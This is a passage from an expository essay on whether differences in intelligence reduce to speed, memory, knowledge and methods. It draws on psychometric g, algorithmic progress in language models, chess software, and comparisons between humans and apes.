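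There is evidence for a biological contribution too. Richard Lynn, who thought better nutrition was the main cause, pointed out in 2009 that babies' scores on developmental tests had been rising at roughly the same rate as older children's IQ scores. Scientific spectacles don't explain why babies sit up or name objects earlier. If healthier pregnancies and better food gave children brains that worked better from the start, part of the Flynn effect is a change in built-in design that required no genetic change. A 2018 Norwegian study compared brothers and found that scores rose within families, then fell among men born after the mid-1970s. This rules out most genetic explanations but doesn't show whether schooling or health was responsible.

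I would not, in other words, treat "not genetic" as meaning "teachable".

Age also affects whether someone can learn a skill. The psychologist Ayako Sakakibara trained 24 Japanese children aged two to six to recognise chords, and all 22 who finished the course became able to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Few adults ever learn to do this, and people often call it an inborn gift. If the same children had first been taught at thirty, their teacher would probably have concluded that they lacked the talent. The teaching test can therefore give different results for the same person at different ages, and an adult's failure to learn is weak evidence that they lacked the talent at birth.

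### Many tools or one good design

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that intelligence is a single thing that a better design could improve. In a 2011 essay, *The Betterness Explosion*, he imagined someone who notices that cars, schools and music can all get better and expects a theory of betterness to improve everything at once, including the search for more betterness. Hanson thinks people who expect an intelligence explosion make a similar mistake. In his view, intelligence is the ability to do many mental tasks, and minds improve mostly by accumulating many tools that each help with only some of those tasks.

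Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length in 2008. Hanson defended Cyc, a project that had employed people since 1984 to type in common-sense facts, and endorsed its founder's view that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Yudkowsky thought that architecture, the general design that lets a mind acquire its tools, mattered much more. Human brains evolved to deal with the savannah, yet people have used the same design to learn algebra and build spacecraft, without needing a separate part for each.

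AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2017, seemed to support Yudkowsky's view. Its predecessors had started from records of human Go games, but it started with only the rules and played against itself. Within three days it could beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, winning 100 games to none. It had not needed the tools that people had accumulated over centuries. Hanson replied that this was a single board game, and that he would be more impressed by a design that gave an advantage across a wide range of tasks.

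Language models are such a design, but both men can find support in them. Pachocki (2026) writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the various techniques in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of text. This counts against the idea that engineers would have to build a mind tool by tool, and language models have far surpassed Cyc. But the process works only because the text contains so much of what people have already worked out, and the same architecture trained on random letters would be useless.

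The disagreement matters to the reduction claim because tools are easier to pass on than designs. If Hanson is right, a weaker mind could catch up by acquiring the stronger one's tools one at a time. On Yudkowsky's view, it might acquire them all and still be slower to make new ones. Engineers could give a weaker AI the better architecture, but that would replace the AI, as installing Rybka replaces Chessmaster.

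### Chess programs on equal hardware

Chess is a good test of the value of software because anyone can run old and new programs on the same computer. *Measuring hardware overhang* (hippke, 2020) estimates how strong the modern program Stockfish would be on older machines. IBM needed a supercomputer to beat Kasparov in 1997, but Stockfish would play about as well on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The better software was worth roughly a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

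Chess players could therefore have closed the gap by waiting ten years for faster machines. This fits the reduction claim even in practice, unlike sorting, where the gap widens without limit. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) had similarly found that better algorithms typically contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware.

It can be hard to say whether a chess program owes its strength to method or to knowledge. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from ten million games, along with evaluations of each position by Stockfish, a program that examines enormous numbers of continuations. The network played fast games against people online at a rating of 2895, about grandmaster level, without looking ahead. It had stored the results of Stockfish's method as knowledge, much as de Groot's masters saw good moves without working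 them out.

### Algorithmic progress in language models

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less computing a new model needs to match an old one. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the sources of these gains. They put the total gain at about 22,000-fold by 2023, but the main innovations they tested in small models could account for less than a tenfold gain.

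Most of the missing improvement turned out to depend on size. Before 2017, language models usually read a text one word at a time and carried forward a summary of what they had read. The transformer, which replaced them, can look back directly at every earlier word. Gundlach and colleagues found that its advantage grows with the amount of computing used in training, so tests on small models miss most of it. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. A new design might reduce the computing needed by only a tenth in a small training run, but by three quarters in one 100,000 times larger. No single figure for algorithmic progress can then be right for models of every size.

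Better training data may have improved models more than better design. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of published model-building recipes and public collections of training text, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Over the period, better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were largely independent, since adding their effects explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores.

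In the terms used here, most of that gain came from accumulated knowledge, which supports the reduction claim and Hanson's side of the argument. But the models were tiny by current standards. Patel and Han suggest that small models gain more from clean text because they have no room for bad text, and that better recipes were mainly valuable for making very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. The engineers' methods are also distinct from the model's. A better way to train is a method that engineers can teach each other, but for the model it is part of the process that made it, and closer to built-in design.

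### The faster fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that seemed to show its models improving much faster than before. The figures concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and measure how well 13 models predicted a sample of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't seen. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing between four equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and a lower loss means better predictions.

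*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity was falling by about 2 per cent a year and is now falling by about 14 per cent.

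This could mean that researchers, or the AIs that help them, have become much better at finding methods. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues for a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and its president described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. The company could then apply its stored-up improvements at once and use computing power it already had. In that case, better methods and more processors would both have contributed, and the published figures don't separate their effects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the sample of code was small and that, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how its models divide up text, which can alter the scores.

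Before the break, pretraining barely improved by this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later and could do far more. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. Pretraining loss leaves out this stage entirely, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

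The o3 model had probably learned better methods for using much the same knowledge, such as working through a problem in stages and checking the result. But it also spends longer on each answer, and the scores don't show how much of the 22 points comes from the extra time. Engineers adjusted the model itself, which makes this one of the borderline cases for the teaching test.

The gains were also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of progress and found that progress on three had sped up with the arrival of models trained to reason, which improved about two to three times as fast as other models. Those three focus on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. There was no acceleration on the fourth, in which a model has five attempts to submit working code for unusual problems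 without outside tools. This pattern looks more like models acquiring particular methods than a rise in some general quality. However, the fourth measure had only about a year of results from before the other three sped up, so it could easily have missed a modest acceleration.

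## Why some people score higher than others

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be better than average at imagining how a shape would look from another side, although the two tasks seem to have little in common. Psychologists summarise this pattern with the general factor, g, which is the nearest thing they have to a measure of the quality of someone's intelligence. If g came from a single property of the brain, we could ask whether that property was speed, memory or something else.

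### How psychologists extract g

Suppose several thousand adults take four tests and their scores correlate like this.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation | Digit span |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vocabulary | 1 | .56 | .48 | .40 |
| Arithmetic | .56 | 1 | .42 | .35 |
| Mental rotation | .48 | .42 | 1 | .30 |
| Digit span | .40 | .35 | .30 | 1 |

To extract a general factor, we find a number for each test, called its loading, so that the product of any two tests' loadings equals the correlation between them. For vocabulary, we multiply its correlations with arithmetic and rotation, then divide by the correlation between arithmetic and rotation: .56 × .48 / .42 = .64. The other two tests' loadings cancel out, so .64 is the square of vocabulary's loading, which is .8. The same method gives .7 for arithmetic, .6 for rotation and .5 for digit span. Each squared loading is the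 share of that test's variation that goes with the factor, and these shares average about 44 per cent. A person's g score is a weighted total of their results, in which vocabulary counts most.

Real tables never fit this neatly. Vocabulary and reading comprehension correlate more strongly than their loadings on g would predict, so psychologists add narrower factors such as verbal and spatial ability. Kovacs and Conway (2016) write in *Process Overlap Theory* that g usually accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the variation in a broad set of tests. They also point out that a table in which every correlation is positive is mathematically guaranteed to yield a general factor. Finding g therefore shows only that the correlations are positive.

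Scores on different tests can correlate without having a single cause. Suppose there are three mental processes, A, B and C, and people who are good at one are no more likely to be good at the others. One test depends equally on A and B, another on B and C, and a third on A and C. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so they correlate at .5. Each test then has a loading of about .71 on the general factor, g, which accounts for half of the variation in scores, yet no process contributes to all three tests. Godfrey Thomson made this kind of argument in 1916, and statisticians have since proved that test scores alone can't distinguish his explanation from a single common cause.

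In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), Pinker compares g to horsepower, which is a meaningful figure but doesn't explain how cars move. He thinks g combines many contributors to the brain's efficiency, such as the thickness of the cortex and the speed of nerve signals, but isn't itself a mechanism. A big engine and a small one with a turbocharger can produce the same horsepower, and two people might likewise reach the same g in different ways. The comparison is a little generous to g, because a car has horsepower even if there are no others to compare it with, while g exists only as a pattern of differences between people. Kovacs and Conway give the example of the last survivor of a meteor strike, who would still have mental abilities but no g.

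Pinker thinks that finding the true scientific theories among all the possible ones depends on "the quality of the intelligence, not just its raw speed". Aaronson replied that his example, a simulated Einstein running a thousand times as fast, already had Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts. Neither said what that talent consists of.

### Four explanations of the correlations

Charles Spearman, who discovered the pattern in 1904, thought people differ in a common supply of "mental energy". Later psychologists have proposed mental speed or working memory instead, as *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* recounts. A common resource of this sort would fit the reduction claim well, because speed and memory are already on its list.

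If there is a common resource, anything that reduces it should make a person worse at every test that loads on g. Brain injuries often don't do this. Some patients lose spatial abilities and keep their verbal ones, while others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that this couldn't happen if people used the same ability for both kinds of test. A defender of the common resource can answer that the injury damaged a narrower ability and left the resource alone. But nobody has identified the resource. One of the more promising candidates, the condition of the brain's white matter (the fibres that connect its regions), explains only about 10 per cent of the variation in g.

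Kovacs and Conway's own explanation is process overlap. They think each test question needs some processes that deal only with particular material, such as words or shapes, and some executive processes, which control attention and are useful for many kinds of material. Scores on different tests correlate because the tests often need the same executive processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* stresses that no single process is necessary for every question on every test.

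The theory predicts bottlenecks. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that a person can make up for a weak verbal process with another verbal process, but can't make up for a weak executive process with a strong one. Suppose a puzzle needs three executive processes, and in one person they work 90, 90 and 50 per cent of the time. That person will solve such puzzles about 40 per cent of the time. Perfecting both strong processes would raise that to only 50 per cent, but raising the weak one to 90 would bring it to 73. If minds work like this, the exchange test will often fail even without any mysterious quality.

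Process overlap theory descends from Thomson's, whose critics pointed out that repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly, although they must share many processes, while some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly. They also cited brain injuries, since damage to a widely shared pool of processes ought to impair almost every ability. Psychologists have used the same patients as evidence against both a common resource and Thomson's theory, its oldest rival. Process overlap explains these findings better than either, because it allows for processes that deal only with words or only with shapes.

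Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, suggest that abilities are unrelated at first and become correlated because they help each other grow. A better short-term memory makes it easier to develop good strategies, for example, and good strategies make better use of short-term memory. They compare the mind to a lake. If biologists found that lakes with cleaner water also had more plants and more kinds of fish, they wouldn't have to assume a general lake factor, because each of these things could be helping the others. The model describes how an ability x grows:

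dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ, added up over every other ability j

aᵢ sets how fast ability i grows, Kᵢ is the level it would reach alone, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. Ability i stops growing when its level, xᵢ, equals Kᵢ plus the help from the other abilities.

Suppose there are only two abilities and each M is 0.5. A child whose limits are 10 and 10 ends up at 20 on both. A child whose limits are 14 and 10 ends up at about 25 and 23, because the advantage in one ability also raises the other. If the two limits were uncorrelated across a population and varied equally, the final abilities would still correlate at .8.

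On this view, a gain in one ability should lead to later gains in others. People with better vocabularies do seem to improve more in reasoning, and people who reason better seem to improve more in vocabulary. But the evidence is hard to interpret. Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 160 Chinese schoolchildren three times and concluded that reasoning and the ability to learn associations strengthen each other. *Inconclusive mutually reinforcing effects between associative learning and fluid intelligence* reanalyses the result and finds that it doesn't settle the matter. *Beyond Structure and Change* argues that g describes how children differ at a given time but doesn't by itself organise how each child develops. It also argues that the effects of abilities on one another change with age.

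Mutual reinforcement between abilities would make the reduction claim hard to test on adults. A slightly better memory at four might have caused the whole of one person's general advantage over another at twenty. But giving the weaker adult a better memory wouldn't supply the gains that the other had compounded over sixteen years.

In 2012 Adam Hampshire and three colleagues reported results from more than 44,000 people who took 12 tests online, and from 16 people who took the same tests in a brain scanner. They identified one brain network for memory and another for reasoning, and concluded that there was no single general factor. Their university announced that the research "debunks the IQ myth". On their account, two tests should correlate to the extent that they use the same networks.

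In *A comment on "Fractionating Intelligence" and the peer review process*, Haier, Karama and colleagues (2014) objected that Hampshire's team had built its conclusion into its method. Factor analysts can describe the same data along different axes. Hampshire's team had found a strong general factor in the brain data, then rotated the axes in a way that forced the factors to be independent. Haier and colleagues also objected that 16 people were too few to be typical, and that three of them didn't fit the two-network pattern. In *RE: Comment about 'Fractionating Human Intelligence'*, Hampshire and Owen (2014) replied that the supposed flaws did not exist and noted that three anonymous experts had reviewed the work.

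The objection about rotation seems right, but it shows only that this analysis couldn't rule out g being a single thing. The dispute may matter less than either side thought. Discover compared the two networks to height and agility, both of which a basketball player needs. We could give every player a single score for basketball ability without assuming it was one thing. Later scans have given the network account some support. *Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* reports that people whose brain activity more clearly showed which task they were doing also tended to do better across the tasks.

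None of the four explanations requires a quality beyond speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods. The explanation based on a common resource of speed or memory clearly involves no such quality. The other three might involve one, because executive processes, the limits on each ability and the layout of brain networks could all be partly built-in design.

### What speed and working memory leave unexplained

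Studies of mental speed have attributed about 35 per cent of the differences in g to the timing of brain responses, and studies of working memory have attributed 50 or 60 per cent of the differences in reasoning to working memory. We can't add these figures and conclude that almost everything is explained, because quick people also tend to have better working memories, so the sum would count the same differences twice. Estimating how much speed and working memory explain together requires putting both into one model.

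*A Hierarchical Watershed Model of Fluid Intelligence in Childhood and Adolescence* examined how speed and working memory relate to reasoning in two groups of young people aged between 5 and 17. In the first group, most of the children had been struggling with attention, learning or memory. Speed and working memory together accounted for 51 per cent of the differences in reasoning in this group and 78 per cent in the second. The two abilities contributed by different amounts in the first group, while the data from the second were compatible with equal contributions.

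Kievit, Davis and colleagues (2016), in *A watershed model of individual differences in fluid intelligence*, had used a similar model with 555 adults. They likened the mind to a river system, in which the condition of many white-matter fibres feeds into several kinds of speed, and these feed into reasoning. A reasoning score in this model combines many separate contributions.

That leaves between 22 and 49 per cent of the differences in reasoning among the young people unexplained. Random measurement error, such as that caused by people having good and bad days, is probably only a small part of this. Chuderski notes that early studies compared a single short task with a single intelligence test, and typically found that the two shared only about 10 per cent of their variation. Newer models use what several tests have in common, which filters out most of the random error. But if a study has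 only one or two tests of reasoning, the quirks of those tests stay in the unexplained part.

Some of the remaining difference in scores could come from another kind of memory. *What is working memory capacity, and how can we measure it?* discusses the possibility that reasoning also depends on how well people retrieve things that are no longer in working memory. Knowledge probably matters less on puzzles made of abstract shapes, although practice with similar puzzles helps. Strategy is a more likely explanation, since the adults in John Duncan's experiments made far fewer mistakes when the researchers split the puzzles into parts for them.

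Nobody has measured all of these things in the same people and then taught the weaker reasoners the methods of the stronger ones, so the remaining differences in scores could still come from methods or from a separate quality.

Tests of working memory also measure control of attention, so a figure of 78 per cent does not mean that giving the slower children more speed and storage would remove that share of the differences.

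### Abilities that go missing one at a time

People with congenital amusia can't recognise or hum simple tunes, although they hear normally and may be very able in other ways. Some autistic people find it hard to work out what others are thinking or feeling but reason extremely well about other things. Bostrom concludes from such cases that ordinary talents need specialised circuits as well as general processing power. He says seeing feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for it, whereas geometry feels hard because we have to use clumsy general-purpose thinking. A machine with dedicated circuits for engineering or business strategy might find those as easy as we find seeing.

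The cases show that a brain's processors aren't interchangeable. Someone with amusia has billions of working neurons but can't assign a few million of them to melody. If the reduction claim meant that only the total amount of processing and memory mattered, amusia would refute it.

A defender can say that the missing circuit is still a processor doing ordinary computing. Psychologists have found that people with amusia often have poor short-term memory for pitch but normal short-term memory for digits, so the deficit may be a shortage of one very specific kind of memory. They could also work around it by using a phone to display the frequency of each note. If they knew the ratios between the notes of "Happy Birthday", they could then identify the song by arithmetic, slowly but correctly. Similarly, an ordinary processor can do every calculation a graphics chip can, but the graphics chip does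 one kind so much faster that some games are unplayable without it.

Specialised hardware in a computer is a form of speed, and enough ordinary speed can replace it, but specialised circuits in the brain are harder to replace. A person with amusia who identified tunes by arithmetic probably couldn't write a good one, and an autistic person who has learned explicit rules for reading faces may still not be able to apply them fast enough in conversation. Some researchers add that this difficulty is partly mutual, because non-autistic people also misread autistic people. The circuit missing in amusia is part of the brain's built-in design, and to that extent Bostrom is right that design makes a difference that instruction doesn't remove.

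His argument is much weaker when he moves from missing talents to talents that no human has ever had. Removing a part can show that a machine needs it, but not that adding another part would let the machine do something new. Amusia is evidence about the parts we already have, so it is poor evidence for circuits that would make quantum mechanics feel as easy as recognising a face, though such circuits may well be possible.

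### Small faults or a different design

If built-in differences explain part of why some people score higher, the high scorers may be better examples of the same design rather than have a better one, as Grace (2015) argues in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*. She imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can do hundreds of miles an hour and others barely move. A slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank needs an afternoon's repair, while an equally slow home-made car might need two centuries of engineering to catch up.

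Some people thought that AI would pass through the whole range of human ability in a moment, because the least and most able human brains are so alike. Grace replied that a dead brain is also very like a living one, yet AI had passed the level of a dead human years ago without promptly reaching the level of a live one.

She attributes the range of human ability to harmful mutations. New ones keep appearing, natural selection keeps removing them, and at any time people carry different numbers of them. This would produce a wide range of ability no matter how hard the basic design was to improve. Faults scattered at random through the brain could also help explain g, since a person with more of them would tend to be slightly worse at many things.

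Geneticists have found some support for this. People with more rare mutations that disable a gene score a little lower on average. But thousands of common variants also affect scores, each by a tiny amount, and it seems odd to call a version of a gene a fault when half the population carries it. Grace claims only that mutations could well be responsible for much of the variation, and that we therefore can't infer much from the range.

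Faults that no teacher can repair count as built-in differences, so her argument doesn't rescue the reduction claim. It does change what a difference in quality between two people would mean. The better mind wouldn't have any ability that the human design lacks. Even a person with no faults would only have reached the top of that design, so we couldn't learn from them what lies above it.

### A general factor among language models

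Researchers have begun to apply the same statistics to language models, treating each model as a person taking a set of tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Nineteen of them had taken the same five tests, which covered general knowledge, science, programming and two levels of mathematics, and one factor accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models and ten tests. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also finds a single general factor, although scores on tests with similar content are correlated beyond what that factor explains.

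These shares are much higher than the 40 to 50 per cent in people, but that doesn't mean models have more general intelligence than people. If we tested everyone between the ages of 4 and 16 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and even running speed would correlate strongly, because older children are better at all of them. Similarly, a language model from 2025 beats one from 2020 at almost everything. When Krakauer removed the effect of release date, the factor's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent.

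Models differ from human test-takers in their range of sizes as well as in having release dates. Companies release large and small models in the same month, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found that the dominant factor on a leaderboard of openly available models appeared to be a proxy for size. Human brains vary far less in size, and a 2015 review by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found that brain volume correlated with IQ at only about .24, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variation. Models also learn from overlapping collections of text, and their makers aim for high scores on the tests used to compare them.

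If Kearns is right, the general factor among models supports the reduction claim. A larger model can store more of its training data and does more computing for each word, so much of what looks like a general quality would be knowledge, memory and processing. We can infer little about people from this, because no single quantity varies between people as size does between models.

The factor may also be weakening. Krakauer found that, on four tests, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step arrived. However, the later group contained just four models, and when he pooled models from all periods, the share hardly fell, from a peak of 95.5 per cent to 93.3. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*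 (2025) found that, across hundreds of models and twelve tests, different skills benefited from different ways of using computing power, which is a reason to expect some divergence between them.

Krakauer also looked at what remained of the scores on the five tests after subtracting the general factor. Hard mathematics correlated positively with advanced science, and easier mathematics with programming, but most other pairs correlated negatively, and the average over all ten pairs was −.24. He takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the subtraction would produce an average correlation of about −.25 even if no model specialised in anything. The five tests had nearly equal loadings on the factor, so subtracting it is much like subtracting each model's own average, and a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other. Only the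 two positive pairs could show real specialisation, and they are based on 19 models.

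## What separates humans from other apes

The differences between people seem small compared with the difference between people and chimpanzees. Humans have flown to the Moon, but hardly anyone thinks a million chimpanzees could build a rocket in a million years. Yudkowsky has an imagined critic go further and argue that chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, even if a device copied skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's. If more time, more chimpanzees and better communication would not be enough, humans must have something else that chimpanzees lack, and this looks like a separate quality of intelligence.

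The argument is incomplete as an exchange test, though, because it gives the chimpanzees more time and greater numbers but leaves each with a chimpanzee's brain and knowledge. A rocket is also an odd standard for comparing two minds, because no human could build one without using what other people had already worked out. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and its first rocket reached space in 1944. An observer of the first 299,000 years might have wrongly concluded that humans couldn't build rockets.

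Researchers have offered three main explanations of the gap: humans have more neurons, they inherit more knowledge, or their brains work in a new way. Only the third would count against the reduction claim, since neurons supply processing and memory, and knowledge is already one of the five ingredients.

### Three times as many neurons

An African elephant's brain is about three times the size of ours, so intelligence can't depend on brain size alone. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counted neurons instead. Her method turns brain tissue into a liquid of loose cell nuclei, which are much easier to count than cells in solid tissue.

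In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), Suzana Herculano-Houzel explains that rodents and primates pack their neurons differently. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is about 35 times as large, because the neurons themselves are bigger. A primate brain with ten times as many is only 10 or 11 times as large. A rodent with a brain as heavy as ours would have about 12 billion neurons. We have 86 billion, the number she would expect in any primate brain of this size. She estimates from brain size that chimpanzees have 28 billion and gorillas 33 billion.

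Elephants have more neurons than humans. In *The elephant brain in numbers*, Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) counted 257 billion, but 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a region that helps to coordinate movement. That leaves about six billion for the rest of the brain. Humans have about 16 billion in the cerebral cortex alone, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Herculano-Houzel thinks our advantage over other animals may simply be that we have the most neurons in the cortex.

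Her figures also show that having many neurons isn't enough to produce technology like ours. She estimates that *Homo erectus* had 62 billion and Neanderthals had between 76 and 90 billion, which is within the modern human range. Neither left anything like our technology, and our own species lacked it for most of its history.

The number of neurons needed for a human mind can't be very exact either. The same review describes three studies of the human cortex in which some people had at least twice as many neurons as others. The lowest count was 7.2 billion, though some of the variation probably comes from the counting methods. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of the cortex in children with severe epilepsy, and many of them still talk and go to school. Half a human cortex has roughly eight billion neurons, and a chimpanzee's whole cortex has about five billion if chimpanzees keep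 the same share of their neurons there as we do. If the number of neurons in the cortex alone separates humans from chimpanzees, the dividing line must be somewhere between those two figures. Otherwise, the way the neurons are organised must matter too.

Yudkowsky attributes most of the difference between humans and other apes to how the brain is organised. He argues that evolution can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would have evolved sooner if enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough. Herculano-Houzel's work suggests food as another reason for the delay. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 60 billion we have gained since our ancestors' brains were the size of an orangutan's need another 360, which great apes probably can't get from their diet. She suggests that our ancestors could get enough energy for such a brain only by cooking. The genetic change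 may have been easier. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in gene regulation, which let the brain grow for longer before birth, may have contributed to its size.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the human brain has different proportions from those of other apes. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* gives the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, as nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex (most of the cortex) in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. But those figures date from the early twentieth century and measure size. *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (Neuroscience News, 2016) reports that Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues counted neurons instead and found no relative expansion of the prefrontal region in humans.

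### How much other primates can hold in mind

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that human intelligence came from an increase in how much information the brain can store and pass between systems such as memory and learning in a given time. Other theorists credit one special ability, but they disagree about whether it was grammar, imitation, working out what others are thinking or something else. Cantlon and Piantadosi point out that humans outperform other primates even at dull tasks that need none of these abilities.

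In one such task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees took 2,208 trials to get 90 per cent right and monkeys took 3,508. Children aged three to five took about 203, and six-year-olds 96. A review of 108 experiments with 14 species found that humans also learned to tell sequences apart much faster than other animals. In a separate experiment, people reached 90 per cent accuracy in 30 trials and macaques in 400. When baboons had to repeat a series of locations, they reliably beat chance with only three or four, while humans managed six.

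Chimpanzees' best-known success is in a similar task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa reported that a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, was better than university students at remembering where five numerals had flashed on a screen for a fifth of a second. Later, people who practised the task did as well as he had. In the version that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, chimpanzees had made about 10,000 attempts over a year of practice. They performed within the human range with five numerals, but with six they were right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for humans.

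The subjects in these comparisons did not have equal resources. A six-year-old has spent years playing games with rules and may guess that the experimenter has one in mind, whereas a chimpanzee has to discover that there is a rule. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction accounts for some of the children's speed. The memory results are harder to explain this way, but the difference between remembering four locations and six seems tiny beside the difference between making a termite stick and making a rocket. The capacity explanation works only if a small difference in memory can have enormous effects.

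### What toddlers do better

Knowledge can have enormous effects because it accumulates. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information in communities and across generations. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), a paper he co-wrote, contrasts this with the usual view that we owe our success to innate brainpower. On Henrich's account, a modern engineer isn't much cleverer than a Stone Age toolmaker but starts with the results of thousands of years of other people's work.

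Chimpanzees also learn from each other, and groups have different traditions, such as cracking nuts with stones, but they don't seem to build on them much. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, asked whether humans have a special talent for learning from others or are just better at everything. They gave 16 kinds of task to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but had not started school. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average.

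The physical tasks included keeping track of a hidden reward, choosing the larger of two quantities and working out which tool would reach some food. The social tasks tested whether participants could copy a solution, communicate by gesture and work out what someone was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
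| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |

Children and chimpanzees both averaged 68 per cent on the physical tasks, but on the social tasks the children averaged 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36. The largest difference was in social learning, where an experimenter showed them how to solve a simple problem. When the food was inside a tube, the children copied the experimenter, while the apes bit the tube or tried to break it, according to *Higher social skills are distinctly human, toddler and ape study reveals* (2007).

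Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans don't simply have more general intelligence, since that would have given the children an advantage on both kinds of task. The match on the physical tasks is less surprising because, according to Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007), the researchers chose children of an age at which their physical skills are about the same as a chimpanzee's. Older children would have easily outperformed the chimpanzees on these tasks. The useful finding is that the children's social skills were already far ahead at that age.

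Without the social learning task, which each participant tried only three times, the children's lead on social tasks falls from 38 points to 20. The overall physical scores also obscure large differences on individual tasks. Only 23 per cent of the children used a stick to pull in a reward, compared with 74 per cent of the chimpanzees, but the children did better on the three tasks that required working out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes, including other people's thoughts.

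Cantlon and Piantadosi think capacity can explain the social results too. Learning by watching is demanding because the learner can't control the pace. In one puzzle-box experiment, some chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys learned one- or two-stage solutions from others, but only children learned the three-stage solution. This result fits their theory well. A shortage of capacity is a less obvious explanation for why chimpanzees scored 10 per cent on problems that Herrmann's team had designed to be simple.

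If inherited knowledge fully explained the difference between humans and other apes, an ape raised like a child should keep up with one. Researchers came close to testing this by giving a child and a bonobo similar experience of spoken English and a keyboard of symbols from infancy. Over nine months, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than he produced, and could tell a request to put water in the Coke from one to put Coke in the water. But he had trouble with requests that joined two objects, such as giving someone the peas and the sweet potatoes.

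The bonobo had access to the knowledge but couldn't absorb it as the child did. So knowledge alone doesn't explain the difference between the species, and humans must also have something that lets them collect knowledge in the first place. The reduction claim holds if that is more memory, but not if it is a special talent for learning from others.

### Isolated bands of hunter-gatherers

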